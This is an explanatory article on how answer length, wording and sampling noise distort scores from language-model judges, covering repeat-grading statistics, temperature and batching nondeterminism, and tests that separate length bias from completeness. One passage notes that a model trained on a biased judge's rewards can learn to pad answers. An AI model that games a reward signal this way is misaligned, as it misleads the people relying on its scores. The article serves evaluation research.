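# How answer length, style and sampling noise distort scores from language-model judges

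## What goes into a judge's score

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to evaluate text, most often another language model's answer. Judges now rate answers, choose between candidates and supply reward signals for training, as Xu, Li and colleagues describe in *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026). A judge's output is often a single number, which depends on the answer's quality but also on its length and wording, and on chance, because a language model can produce different outputs from the same input.

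In an invented example, a developer asks a language-model judge to score two answers to the question of why ice floats on water. The short answer reads, "Water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the liquid around it." The padded answer makes the same point, but it also compliments the question, repeats the point in other words and ends with a summary, which makes it four times as long without adding any facts. The judge scores each answer separately from 1 to 10, and gives the short one 7 and the padded one 8. When the developer runs the judge again on the same texts with the same prompt, both answers get 8.

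A developer can't tell from either run alone whether padding an answer raises its score. The first run suggests that it does, and the second that it makes no difference. The gap in the first run could come from a consistent tendency to score long answers higher, from luck, or (less plausibly here) from the padded answer being better.

### What a judge does, and why people use one

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the method its usual name, and their reasons for using it still hold. They wanted to evaluate chatbots on open-ended questions, where many different answers can be good. One of their 80 questions is to write an engaging travel blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. A few lines of code can check the first letters, but not whether the post is engaging. Older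 automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words an answer shares with a reference text. Most open-ended questions have no reference text, and even where one exists, the count can mislead. For example, "a litre of frozen water weighs less than a litre of liquid" is a correct answer about ice, but it shares few words with the short answer above.

Having people judge such answers is slow and expensive, and Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) note in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* that expert assessment is also prone to inconsistency. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, the strongest judge they tested, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. This result did much to justify using language models as judges. But it concerns which of two answers is better, and human raters may also favour long answers, so high agreement does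 not show that a score is unbiased.

To score an answer, a program inserts the question and the answer into a prompt template that contains the grading instructions. The judge model then generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the program extracts the score from that text. The model usually draws each token at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. This randomness is one reason the same answer can receive a 7 on one run and an 8 on the next.

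The 7s and 8s in the ice example are pointwise scores, meaning the judge graded each answer on its own. In a pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Pointwise scoring requires fewer judgments when there are many answers, since eight answers need eight gradings but form 28 pairs, and 64 answers form 2,016 pairs. However, Zheng and colleagues pointed out that a pointwise judge may miss a subtle difference between two answers because it never sees them together. They also expected absolute scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes, so a 7.8 from last year's judge and a 7.8 from this year's may mean different things.

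A judge can still favor a padded answer when it is shown both answers together. Zheng and colleagues lengthened 23 list answers by adding rephrased copies of the items already in them, and two of the three judges they tested preferred the padded version in 91% of cases. The third judge, GPT-4, did far better. All three were 2023 models.

### Rubrics

A developer can let the judge form an overall impression or give it a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for checking an answer. Rubrics come from educational measurement. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) defines a rubric for language models as a structured set of explicit, separate criteria, each of which can be checked independently and reproducibly. Teachers also use holistic rubrics, which produce one overall grade, but *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for rubric-based grading, defaults to analytic rubrics,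 in which the judge scores each criterion separately.

In the simplest version each criterion is a yes-or-no matter, and the total is a weighted sum, as in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026):

score = w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₘgₘ

Here gₖ is 1 if the answer meets criterion k and 0 if not, and wₖ is that criterion's weight. For the ice question, a rubric might give 5 points for stating that water expands on freezing, 5 for stating that ice is less dense than liquid water, and 3 for explaining why water expands. The short answer earns 10 of the 13 points. The padded answer also earns 10 if the judge applies the criteria correctly, because repetition meets no new criterion.

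Real rubrics can be much larger. *Medmarks* (2026) describes HealthBench, a benchmark that tests how models handle conversations about health. Its rubrics, written by 262 physicians from 60 countries, contain 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, or roughly ten for each. A judge that uses such a rubric still produces a pointwise score, since it grades one answer without comparing it to another. The rubric narrows the judge's discretion but does not remove it, because a person or model still has to decide whether a given paragraph "explains why the expansion happens".

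### Quality, bias and noise

With or without a rubric, it helps to think of the score as a sum:

score = quality + bias + noise

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a judge's score into quality, bias and noise. Quality is the reward that a perfect grader would give for the task. Bias covers all the judge's systematic preferences, such as those for verbosity or for answers that include claims of their own correctness, and noise is whatever remains.

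When a judge grades the same answer repeatedly, bias shifts every score by the same amount, while noise pushes some scores up and others down and averages out over many runs. Measurement science has long made this distinction. The JCGM, the international committee behind the standard vocabulary of metrology, defines systematic error as the component that stays constant or varies predictably over repeated measurements, and notes that a correction can compensate for it once its size is known. It defines random error as the component that varies unpredictably, and the usual assumption is that its average is zero.

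*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models the observed score as true utility plus noise, and counts both length preference and the randomness of text generation as sources of that noise. This is good enough for some purposes, but the two respond differently to repeated grading. Averaging a hundred gradings of the padded ice answer would remove almost all the randomness but leave any preference for length unchanged.

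The invented scores show how little we can conclude from a few gradings. Every row below reproduces the same four scores, 7 and 8 for the short answer and 8 and 8 for the padded one.

| Explanation | Quality of short answer | Quality of padded answer | Bias from padding | Noise, short answer (runs 1, 2) | Noise, padded answer (runs 1, 2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The judge rewards padding | 7.5 | 7.5 | +0.5 | −0.5, +0.5 | 0, 0 |
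| Luck alone | 7.75 | 7.75 | 0 | −0.75, +0.25 | +0.25, +0.25 |
| The padded answer is better | 7.5 | 8 | 0 | −0.5, +0.5 | 0, 0 |

More runs would test whether the gap between the two averages is just luck, because if it is, the gap will close. But they can't show whether the judge is rewarding padding or has correctly spotted a better answer, because the gap stays at half a point in both cases. Telling these apart requires outside knowledge about the content of the answers.

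The unwanted parts of a score can be large. *The Coin Flip Judge* (2026) had two judges grade the same answers 50 times and found that noise made up 44.7% of the variance in pointwise scores. The direction of length bias also varies between judges. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), several judges favoured expanded answers, while Claude leaned towards the shorter ones.

The sum is a simplification. A judge whose scale stops at 10 cannot add half a point to an answer that already has 10, so the bias may depend on the quality. A judge may also be harsher on padding in an answer to a factual question than in an essay. The sum is still useful because it separates noise, which repeated scoring can reduce, from bias, which requires a correction or a better judge.

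### Why quality is itself in dispute

The remaining term is the answer's true quality, which Wang and colleagues note is usually unobservable for open-ended answers. This is the biggest problem when measuring the effect of length, because longer answers often contain more useful material.

Suppose another answer to the ice question adds that water molecules, as they freeze, lock into an open lattice that takes up more room than the liquid. A physics student would probably call this longer answer better than the short one, but the parent of a six-year-old might not. A judge can give the longer answer a higher score, a 9, without making an error.

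*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits the quality that a judge perceives into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers properties such as correctness and consistency, and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and tends to grow with length. GPT-4 then compared altered answers with ordinary ones. Answers made three times as long by repeating the same text lost to the originals, and so did answers full of broad, unrelated detail. Answers from a prompt that called for thorough coverage beat the ordinary ones, which in turn beat concise ones. Hu and colleagues concluded that length affects a judge's preference mainly because longer answers tend to contain more information.

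That is good evidence that judges do more than count words, but weaker evidence that the judge was right. Hu and colleagues define quality as the judge perceives it, so their experiments show that GPT-4 rewarded extra information, but not whether a reader wanted it. *Judging the Judges* includes clearer cases, in which one answer is complete and the other is cut short. Every judge correctly chose the longer answer in at least 88% of these pairs.

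Rubrics can also reward length. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the safety document for a model release, acknowledges that a longer answer to a HealthBench question may be better because it contains more valuable information. A longer answer also has more chances to meet positive criteria, though needless length makes an answer less useful to patients and clinicians. An answer that mentions everything will meet more of the physicians' criteria than one that picks out what matters, and the weighted sum may include no penalty to offset this. OpenAI therefore publishes these scores both with and without an adjustment for length.

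To show length bias, one therefore has to change an answer's length while holding the quality of its content fixed, and see whether the score changes. A correlation between length and score is not enough. Xu and colleagues generalize this test by calling a judge unbiased if its expected score stays the same after an edit that preserves an answer's factual content and logical structure. Using the expected score averages out sampling noise, and restricting the edit is meant to hold quality fixed. To test for length bias, they add a few explanatory or transitional phrases that don't change the meaning.

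A well-placed "for this reason" can make a text easier to follow, so a skeptic could fairly argue that the judge's score reflected a real improvement in the answer. Xu and colleagues checked this by having people rate the rewritten answers, and found that the rated quality was maintained.

### When the score becomes a reward

So far the score has only described an answer. It can also shape the model that writes the next one. In reinforcement learning a model produces answers, each answer receives a number called a reward, and training makes highly rewarded answers more likely. The model in training is the policy. A common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each prompt the policy samples several answers, which together form a group (64 of them in the original work). Each answer then gets an advantage, the number that tells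 training how strongly to reinforce or discourage it:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four answers receive rewards of 6, 7, 7 and 8, the mean is 7 and the standard deviation is about 0.71, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Training pushes the policy away from the answer that received 6 and towards the one that received 8. An older method, PPO, estimates the baseline with an additional model, typically about as large as the policy. GRPO uses the group's average instead, so it doesn't need that model.

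The formula works with rewards from any source. In *DeepSeekMath*, a trained reward model scored solutions to mathematics problems. For creative writing, instruction following and health advice, where a program can seldom verify the answer, a judge's pointwise score can serve as the reward, and Wang and colleagues describe a growing body of work that uses rubric scores this way. The advantage then reflects the judge's errors as well as the quality of the answer. Noise favours different answers at different times, but a bias towards padding favours padded answers whenever they appear in a group, so the policy can learn to pad.

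## Measuring how much the score changes when the same answer is graded again

Noise is the easiest part of a judge's score to measure. The developer has the judge grade the same answers several times and measures how much the scores vary, which requires no human ratings or agreement about what makes an answer good. In published tests, some judges almost never changed a score, while others changed their verdict on nearly four in ten items. Part of this range comes from differences in how the tests were designed.

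### Where the randomness enters

Before a judge writes its score, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Suppose that for the short ice answer, it assigns 60% to "7" and 40% to "8". The sampling software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to 1. At temperature 1, the split stays at 60–40. At 0.5 it becomes 69–31, at 0.1 it becomes 98–2, and at 0 the judge always writes "7".

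Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't remove the judge's uncertainty between 7 and 8. This answer would average 7.4 over many runs at temperature 1, but it gets a 7 every time at temperature 0. *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* (Schroeder and Wood-Doughty, 2024) calls this "fixed randomness", because a repeatable output is still only one draw from the judge's distribution. In the paper's experiment, three judges picked the best of five answers 100 times at a temperature of 0.25, with only the random seed changing. The judges agreed with each other at a rate of 0.43 in the median run, but the rate ranged from 0.17 to 1.00 across runs.

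Many judges write out their reasoning before the score, and the software samples every token of that too. The reasoning might begin with praise for the short answer's accuracy in one run, and with its failure to explain why water expands in another. The rest of the reasoning builds on that opening, so the two runs can reach the score with quite different probabilities for "7" and "8".

Repeated runs at temperature 0 don't always match, even though they involve no sampling. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that a busy language-model server processes requests from several users together in batches of varying size, and that the graphics processor (GPU) splits up its sums differently for different batch sizes. The discrepancies are tiny, but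 *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) points out that they can change which token ranks first when the top two are nearly tied. The model then generates every later token based on the changed one.

The main cause of nondeterminism in LLM inference is that batch size varies with server load, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes from Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The lab also multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got a result identical to the last bit each time, which is evidence against the common explanation that parallel hardware itself is the cause. According to *The Token Not Taken* (2026), a fixed random seed makes the sampling repeatable, but making the numerical part repeatable requires software whose results don't depend on the batch. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism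 in LLM Inference* found that outputs also differ between GPU versions and between numbers of GPUs, most of all in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

A test of GPT-4.1 suggests that writing out its reasoning makes a judge's verdicts less repeatable. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had the model compare two fixed answers to each of 500 prompts at temperature 0, using a pinned model version and repeating every setup on the same day. When the judge reasoned before its verdict, 17.7% to 21.2% of the outcomes (win, tie or loss) changed on the second run. When it gave only the verdict, 2.0% to 7.0% changed. Some of the verdict-only prompts also left out other instructions, but the gap was just as wide (19.3% against 2.0%) under criteria that put accuracy first, where the prompts differed less. This fits the numerical explanation,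 since a longer text has more places where a near-tie between possible next tokens can flip. Greater consistency doesn't make the verdict-only judge better, and that judge also declared far more ties, which are discussed in a later section on scoring formats.

### How to run the test

The developer fixes the answers, the prompt, the model version and the sampling settings, and has the judge grade each answer k times in separate calls. The settings should match those the judge will have in real use, since a test at temperature 0 shows little about a judge that will run at 0.7. Some software caches responses and returns the stored copy when a request is repeated, which would make any judge look perfectly consistent. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) turned caching off for their repeat runs in *Reliability without Validity*.

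It also helps to finish the runs within a short period, because a provider can change a hosted model. To check for such changes during an audit of essay grading, Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had every judge regrade the same 12 essays at temperature 0 at the start, middle and end of data collection. Even an announced change, the replacement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 4.6, lowered the average essay score by 133 points on a scale of 0 to 1,000. A developer who mixed the two versions would mistake that shift for noise.

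Four statistics describe the result. Let xᵢⱼ be the score of answer i in run j, and x̄ᵢ the average score of answer i over its k runs. The simplest statistic is exact agreement:

exact agreement = number of answers with k identical scores / number of answers

Exact agreement treats a change from 7 to 8 like a change from 2 to 9, and it tends to fall as k rises. It also flatters a judge that gives almost everything an 8. The standard deviation of each answer's scores measures the size of the changes:

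sᵢ = √[ Σⱼ (xᵢⱼ − x̄ᵢ)² / (k − 1) ]

Some authors divide by k instead of k − 1, which makes the standard deviation 18% smaller when k is 3. With so few runs, the standard deviation for any one answer is unreliable. An answer with a 60–40 split between 7 and 8 has a 28% chance of getting three identical scores and looking stable. It is therefore better to average the squared standard deviations across answers, which gives the noise variance W. Its square root, √W, is the typical noise in points.

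Whether that is a lot depends on how far apart the answers are. The variance of the averages x̄ᵢ measures this, but the averages still contain some noise, so the developer subtracts it to get the variance between answers, B:

B = variance of the averages − W/k

The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is the share of the variance in single scores that comes from differences between answers. The last statistic compares the two spreads directly:

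ICC = B / (B + W)

spread ratio = √(B / W)

The ratio and the ICC carry the same information, since the ICC equals r²/(r² + 1), where r is the ratio. A ratio of 1 gives an ICC of 0.5, a ratio of 2 gives 0.8, and a ratio of 3 gives 0.9. This formula gives the one-way ICC. Another common version, ICC(3,1), first removes any shift that affects a whole run.

### A worked example

Suppose the developer from the ice example has the judge grade five answers four times each. The first three are the short answer, the padded answer and the answer that explains the lattice. The fourth says only that ice is "lighter", and the fifth wrongly says that ice floats because it is cold.

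| Answer | Four scores | Average | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 7, 8, 7, 8 | 7.50 | 0.58 |
| Padded | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 8.00 | 0 |
| Lattice | 9, 9, 8, 9 | 8.75 | 0.50 |
| Vague | 5, 6, 4, 5 | 5.00 | 0.82 |
| Wrong | 3, 3, 4, 2 | 3.00 | 0.82 |

Only the padded answer got the same score every time, so exact agreement is 20%. The noise variance W is 0.38, which makes the typical noise 0.62 points. The five averages have a variance of 5.70, and subtracting W/4 leaves 5.60 for B. This gives a spread ratio of 3.8 and an ICC of 0.94.

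The ICC is 0.94 even though exact agreement is only 20%, because the judge moves most of these scores by a point while the answers lie up to six points apart. Real tests show the same pattern. In *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026), the most stable judge had an ICC of 0.992 and an average exact agreement of 72%. That ICC also describes scores averaged over the runs, which vary less than single scores.

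The ICC depends heavily on which answers the developer includes. Removing the vague answer and the wrong answer from the example lowers the noise to 0.44 points, because those two had the most unstable scores. But the ICC also drops, from 0.94 to 0.64, because the remaining three answers have such similar scores. This matters when a developer validates a judge on a mix of good and terrible answers and then uses it to choose between several good ones, as happens inside a training group.

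*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns about KR-20, a reliability coefficient that people calculate from a single run by comparing the results on different rubric criteria. A single run has no repeated scores, so KR-20 can't isolate the judge's noise. In one case KR-20 was 0.52, and it would have been the same on those answers if the grader had made no errors.

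Averaging reduces the noise at a known rate. When the errors of k gradings are independent, their variances add up to kW. The average divides the sum of the errors by k, which divides the variance by k², so the variance of the average is W/k and its standard deviation is

√W / √k

In the example, a single grading has a standard deviation of 0.62 points, an average of four has 0.31, and an average of 16 has 0.15. Halving the noise takes four times as many gradings. When two answers are compared, the noise is larger by a factor of √2 because both averages are noisy. With four gradings each, the difference between the short and the padded answer has a standard error of 0.44 points, so the observed gap of half a point could easily be due to chance. With about 13 gradings of each answer, a gap of that size would be twice its standard error.

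The formula assumes independent errors, but ten runs at temperature 0 are mostly nearly identical. Averaging them brings the result closer to the judge's usual temperature-0 score, but no closer to the 7.4 it would average with sampling.

### What repeat-grading tests have found

Temperature has a large effect on how much a judge's score changes when it grades the same answer again. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a judge rate how sycophantic 30 answers were, from −10 for extreme rejection of the user's view to +10 for extreme flattery. They repeated each grading five times at each of three temperatures. The average standard deviation per answer rose from 0.07 points at temperature 0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1.0. The rank correlation between the judge's average scores and the intended level of sycophancy stayed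 near 0.88.

Noise would have reordered the answers much more often if they had been similar in quality. The 30 answers came from only three levels, and the judge's average scores for those levels in the full dataset were far apart, at about −9, 6 and 9.5. Noise of one point seldom moves an answer from one level to the next, and averaging five runs had already reduced the noise to about 0.45.

Sunkavalli's audit is the largest of these tests of pointwise scores. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the main data, then had 12 judges from four providers grade 977 Portuguese and 1,400 English essays three times each at temperature 0.7. One judge became unavailable before the English essays were graded. On the Portuguese essays, the grading noise had a standard deviation of 43 points out of 1,000 (a variance of 1,877), while scores for different essays on the same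 prompt had a standard deviation of 117 points, giving a spread ratio of 2.7 and an ICC of 0.88. Nine of the judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single grading, and the other three needed two.

A smaller set of runs at temperature 0 tested how much of this noise came from sampling. The change removed 38% to 100% of the variance between repeated gradings, depending on the judge. One judge became perfectly repeatable, but for the judge with the smallest reduction, the standard deviation fell by only about a fifth. The audit used a hosted service, so batching is a likely cause of the remaining variance, though the design can't confirm it.

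Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report one of the most repeatable judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 100 short texts three times each at temperature 0, scoring how well they aligned with human values from 0 to 10. The ICC was 0.977, 94% of the texts got the same score all three times, and the standard deviation of a text's three scores averaged 0.09 points. The choice of texts raised the ICC, because Schreiber and Goldstein selected about equal numbers with low, middling and high scores, which widens the spread between texts.

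The average also hides how unevenly the noise was spread. If 94 texts had no variation, the other six must have had standard deviations averaging about 1.5 points to bring the overall average up to 0.09. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), Llama 3 8B graded 300 answers three times from 0 to 100. It gave 97.3% of them the same score all three times, so the overall average standard deviation of 0.28 points implies an average of about 10 points for the remaining eight. A developer should therefore look at the answers whose scores vary most as well as the average.

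Expressed as a share of the scale, the noise in three of these tests rises with temperature:

| Test | Temperature | Typical noise, as share of scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bohacek and colleagues | 0 | 0.3% |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 0 | 0.9% |
| Bohacek and colleagues | 0.5 | 2.9% |
| Sunkavalli | 0.7 | 4.3% |
| Bohacek and colleagues | 1.0 | 5.0% |

The judges and tasks differ between rows. Sunkavalli's figure comes from the pooled variance, which gives a slightly higher number than averaging the standard deviations. Only the three rows from Bohacek and colleagues isolate the effect of temperature.

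In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) report much lower consistency. They ran three open-weight judges three times on each of several tasks, with sampling on, and measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Researchers often ask for at least 0.8. When the judges decided whether a summary was consistent with its source, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen 3. When the judges compared chatbot conversations, alpha was lower, from 0.27 to 0.56, and even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

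Several differences in design push these numbers below Schreiber and Goldstein's. Haldar and Hockenmaier left sampling on, and two of their three judges were reasoning models, whereas the essay judges in Sunkavalli's audit were limited to 100 tokens, which left no room for reasoning before the score. Haldar and Hockenmaier's judges also had to choose between two or three labels, so a small change in a judge's leaning can flip the verdict, whereas it might move a score on a 10-point scale by one point. Consistency also depended on what was being rated. When the same three judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, all of them were much less consistent about fluency than the better two were about coherence.

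Haldar and Hockenmaier also found that, on the summary-consistency task, a majority vote over three runs raised accuracy from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama, from 69.8% to 72.3% for DeepSeek and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen. Turning sampling off lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.7 points compared with an average single run. They conclude that removing the randomness hurts performance, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for voting, because the losses are no bigger than the ordinary variation between runs.

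Tests from the second half of 2026 confirm that newer judges can still change their verdicts at temperature 0. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) tested four Gemini and Claude judges on one cloud platform with fixed model versions. Variation in verdicts on individual items ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku to between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, reaching about 40% on close calls. Yorke found that GPT-4.1's verdicts also changed most on close calls, with 43.4% of outcomes changing on a rerun when the first result was a tie, compared with about 5% when it was a strong preference.

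Yorke's reruns changed 21.2% of the individual outcomes under the benchmark's standard instructions, but the overall score moved by only about one point out of 100 because the changes went in both directions and mostly cancelled. This variation is often acceptable when comparing two models on 500 prompts, but not when using each verdict as a training label. On a leaderboard of 28 models, one point was also enough to move the tested model between 7th and 11th place.

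### Why a repeatable judge can still be wrong

Repeat grading can't reveal a bias, as the ice example showed, and some judges in the essay audit had large ones. On average, the most lenient judge scored the Portuguese essays 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points below. Even after averaging three gradings, Sonnet's typical error on a single essay (the root-mean-square error) was 243 points. If its noise was about average for the panel, grading each essay a thousand times would reduce this to about 242.

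The human scores are also imperfect, because they came from websites where students submit practice essays, with one set of scores per essay. The English essays allow a fairer comparison because two trained people graded each one. On three of the four sets of English essays, every judge differed more from the human scores than the two people differed from each other. Having the judges grade each essay more times can't close that gap, but using human scores to correct them can narrow it. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's average offset on 100 essays with human scores and subtracted it, which reduced the typical error on the Portuguese essays from 191 to 160 points. Most of the remaining error was disagreement about particular essays, which subtracting a constant can't correct.

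Tiwari found that the more repeatable of two judges was the less accurate one. When grading the same answers repeatedly, Llama 3 8B gave identical scores to 97.3% of them and Qwen 2.5 7B to 92.3%, but their correlations with the average of nine human ratings were only 0.28 and 0.34. Llama also scored the answers 23 points too high on average. Disagreement among the human raters can't explain these errors, since their ratings had an average correlation of 0.97 with each other. Both judges are small, and all the answers came from a very weak model, so the exact figures may not apply to stronger systems.

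Norman and colleagues found the same problem in pairwise comparisons, where a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. They tested 21 judges at temperature 0 and showed each pair of answers in both orders, so a fair judge would choose the first position about half the time. Of the 16 judges they also ran repeatedly, Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, with a reliability of 0.992, but its rate of choosing the first position was 19 percentage points away from one half. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a reliability of 0.988 and a deviation of 12.5 points.

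Norman and colleagues recommend at least three runs. They also recommend checking a judge with a repeatability above 0.95 for position bias before calling it reliable. For a pointwise judge, which has no order to swap, the equivalent check is to change an answer's length but not its content and compare the scores.

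## Measuring whether length itself raises the score

Changing an answer's length without changing its content takes more work than swapping two answers, so many evaluations rely on simpler evidence. The simplest is a correlation between length and score. A regression that accounts for human ratings gives stronger evidence, and editing an answer gives the strongest, provided the edit changes only the length.

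### Correlating length with score

Calculating the correlation between answer length and score takes only a word count for each answer, with no new answers or gradings. Mohanty, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks*, did this for a benchmark of questions about designing plastics and other polymers. Their judge, GPT-OSS-20B, gave open-ended answers pointwise scores from 1 to 7. The correlation was 0.11 and 0.03 for two models they had trained, and 0.15 for GPT-5. A correlation of 0.15 means that length linearly explains about 2% of the variance in scores.

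Average length didn't rise steadily with score, though. For one of the trained models, answers averaged 5 words at a score of 1, 72 at a score of 6, and 37 at a score of 7. GPT-5's answers were longest at a score of 5, averaging 255 words. Within the same type of task, the correlation between length and score was positive for some models and negative for others.

Mohanty and colleagues conclude that verbosity had a limited effect on their scores. Their numbers make a strong, uniform reward for length unlikely, but they don't rule out a length bias. A judge might add points to an answer for its length and subtract as many for rambling. Pooling different questions can also hide a bias, since a perfect answer to one question may take ten words and a mediocre answer to another may take 200.

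Comparing answers to the same question avoids the pooling problem. In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023) had one model write 100 answers to each of three writing prompts. GPT-4 then compared the answers in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. It tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always did when the difference in length was large. As Saito and colleagues point out, this doesn't prove a bias, because the longer answers may have been better.

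### Accounting for completeness

Suppose the developer from the ice example collects eight answers to the question of why ice floats. People count how many of four relevant facts each answer covers, and the judge grades each answer often enough to average out the noise. For every level of completeness there is a shorter and a longer answer:

| Facts covered | Shorter answer | Score | Longer answer | Score |
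| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 words | 3.0 | 40 words | 3.2 |
| 2 | 60 words | 5.0 | 80 words | 5.2 |
| 3 | 100 words | 7.0 | 120 words | 7.2 |
| 4 | 140 words | 9.0 | 160 words | 9.2 |

The correlation between length and score is 0.98, and the best-fitting line rises by 4.8 points per 100 words. But two answers that cover the same facts differ by only 0.2 points for 20 extra words, or 1 point per 100 words. A regression separates the two effects:

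score = a + b × words + c × facts covered

Here b is 0.01 points per word and c is 1.6 points per fact. In this sample, 100 extra words come with 2.38 extra facts on average, which are worth 3.8 points. The raw slope of 4.8 points per 100 words is therefore 1.0 from length itself and 3.8 from completeness, so completeness accounts for about four fifths of the apparent length effect.

When the answers cover many questions, the developer gives each question its own constant a, so that the regression compares only answers to the same question. A human rating of overall quality can replace the count of facts. The rating also covers differences that the count misses, such as when a longer answer explains the same facts more clearly.

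The human ratings have to be accurate. If the fact counts in this example had random errors with a standard deviation of a quarter of a fact, the regression would, in a large sample of this kind, give a length effect of almost 3 points per 100 words instead of 1. An inaccurate count accounts for only part of the difference in completeness, and the regression attributes the rest to length. The error is this large because length and completeness are very strongly correlated. Including long answers with few facts and short ones with many would make the estimate much less sensitive to such errors.

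### When the human ratings favour length too

Holding the human rating fixed removes any preference for length that people share with the judge. The remaining effect is how much more the judge rewards length than people do, which may be all a developer needs to know if the judge is a substitute for human raters.

Saito and colleagues designed an early measure for this purpose. They used HH-RLHF, a dataset of human choices between pairs of chatbot conversations, in which people also tended to choose the longer one. The measure builds on accuracy parity, a fairness criterion that requires a classifier to be equally accurate for two groups. Here the groups are the pairs in which people chose the shorter text and those in which they chose the longer:

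verbosity bias = P(judge disagrees, when people chose the shorter) − P(judge disagrees, when people chose the longer)

In pairwise comparisons, Saito and colleagues' measure of length bias was 0.328 for GPT-4 and 0.428 for GPT-3.5. A positive value means that when the judge disagrees with people, it tends to favour the longer text. The measure treats a five-word difference in length the same as a 500-word difference, so they recommend also plotting the judge's agreement with people against the length difference.

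Mistakes in the human labels can also inflate the measure. Suppose the longer text is truly better in 70% of pairs, and one label in five is wrong. A judge that always picks the better text would disagree with 37% of the labels that favour the shorter text, but only 10% of those that favour the longer. This perfect judge would have a verbosity bias of 0.27, not far below GPT-4's.

Reference scores for single answers can be just as unreliable. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) describes a request for a title in which two answers both had a reference score of 10. One was a suitable title, and the other was a long, incoherent text that contained a title among poems and unrelated instructions. The paper attributes this to verbosity bias, though a single case could equally be a labelling error. Either way, a regression that relied on these scores would treat the two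 answers as equally good.

### How the judge's noise can look like length bias

Wei, He and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Evaluation of LLM-as-a-Judge in LLM Alignment Tasks*, use almost the same measure for pairwise comparisons, but they correct it for the judge's own inconsistency. Let q be the probability that noise flips a verdict. The judge's observed agreement with people is then

observed agreement = q + (1 − 2q) × agreement without noise

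and solving for the last term gives

agreement without noise = (observed agreement − q) / (1 − 2q)

Suppose a judge without noise would agree with people 90% of the time, whether they chose the longer or the shorter text. If noise flips 5% of its verdicts when people chose the longer text and 20% when they chose the shorter, the observed agreement is 86% in the first group and 74% in the second. That looks like a length bias of 0.12, although the judge has none. The noise could differ in this way if one group contained more close calls, where verdicts change most in repeat tests. When the flip rate q is the same in both groups, noise makes a real bias look smaller, by a factor of 1 − 2q.

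Wei and colleagues estimated q by repeating each comparison five times. For GPT-4o, q was about 3% to 4% at a temperature of 0.1 and 5% to 9% at 0.7. A difference in q would therefore create an apparent bias of at most a few percentage points for that judge. The correction accounts only for the judge's noise, not for mistakes in the human labels.

In pointwise scoring, noise mostly causes trouble through small samples, as in the first run of the ice example.

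### Lengthening an answer without adding content

An edit test estimates length bias without human ratings of quality. The developer writes a longer version of each answer, has people check that it makes the same claims and mistakes, and has the judge score both versions separately. The average change in score is the estimate of length bias. Both versions answer the same question with the same content, so neither the difficulty of the question nor the quality of the original can explain the change.

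Editing many answers is better than grading one pair many times. The ice judge had to grade each version about 13 times before a half-point gap stood out from the noise. With 50 pairs and one grading of each version, the same noise adds a standard error of 0.12 points to the average change. Using 50 pairs can also show whether padding affects some kinds of answer more than others, which grading one pair repeatedly can't.

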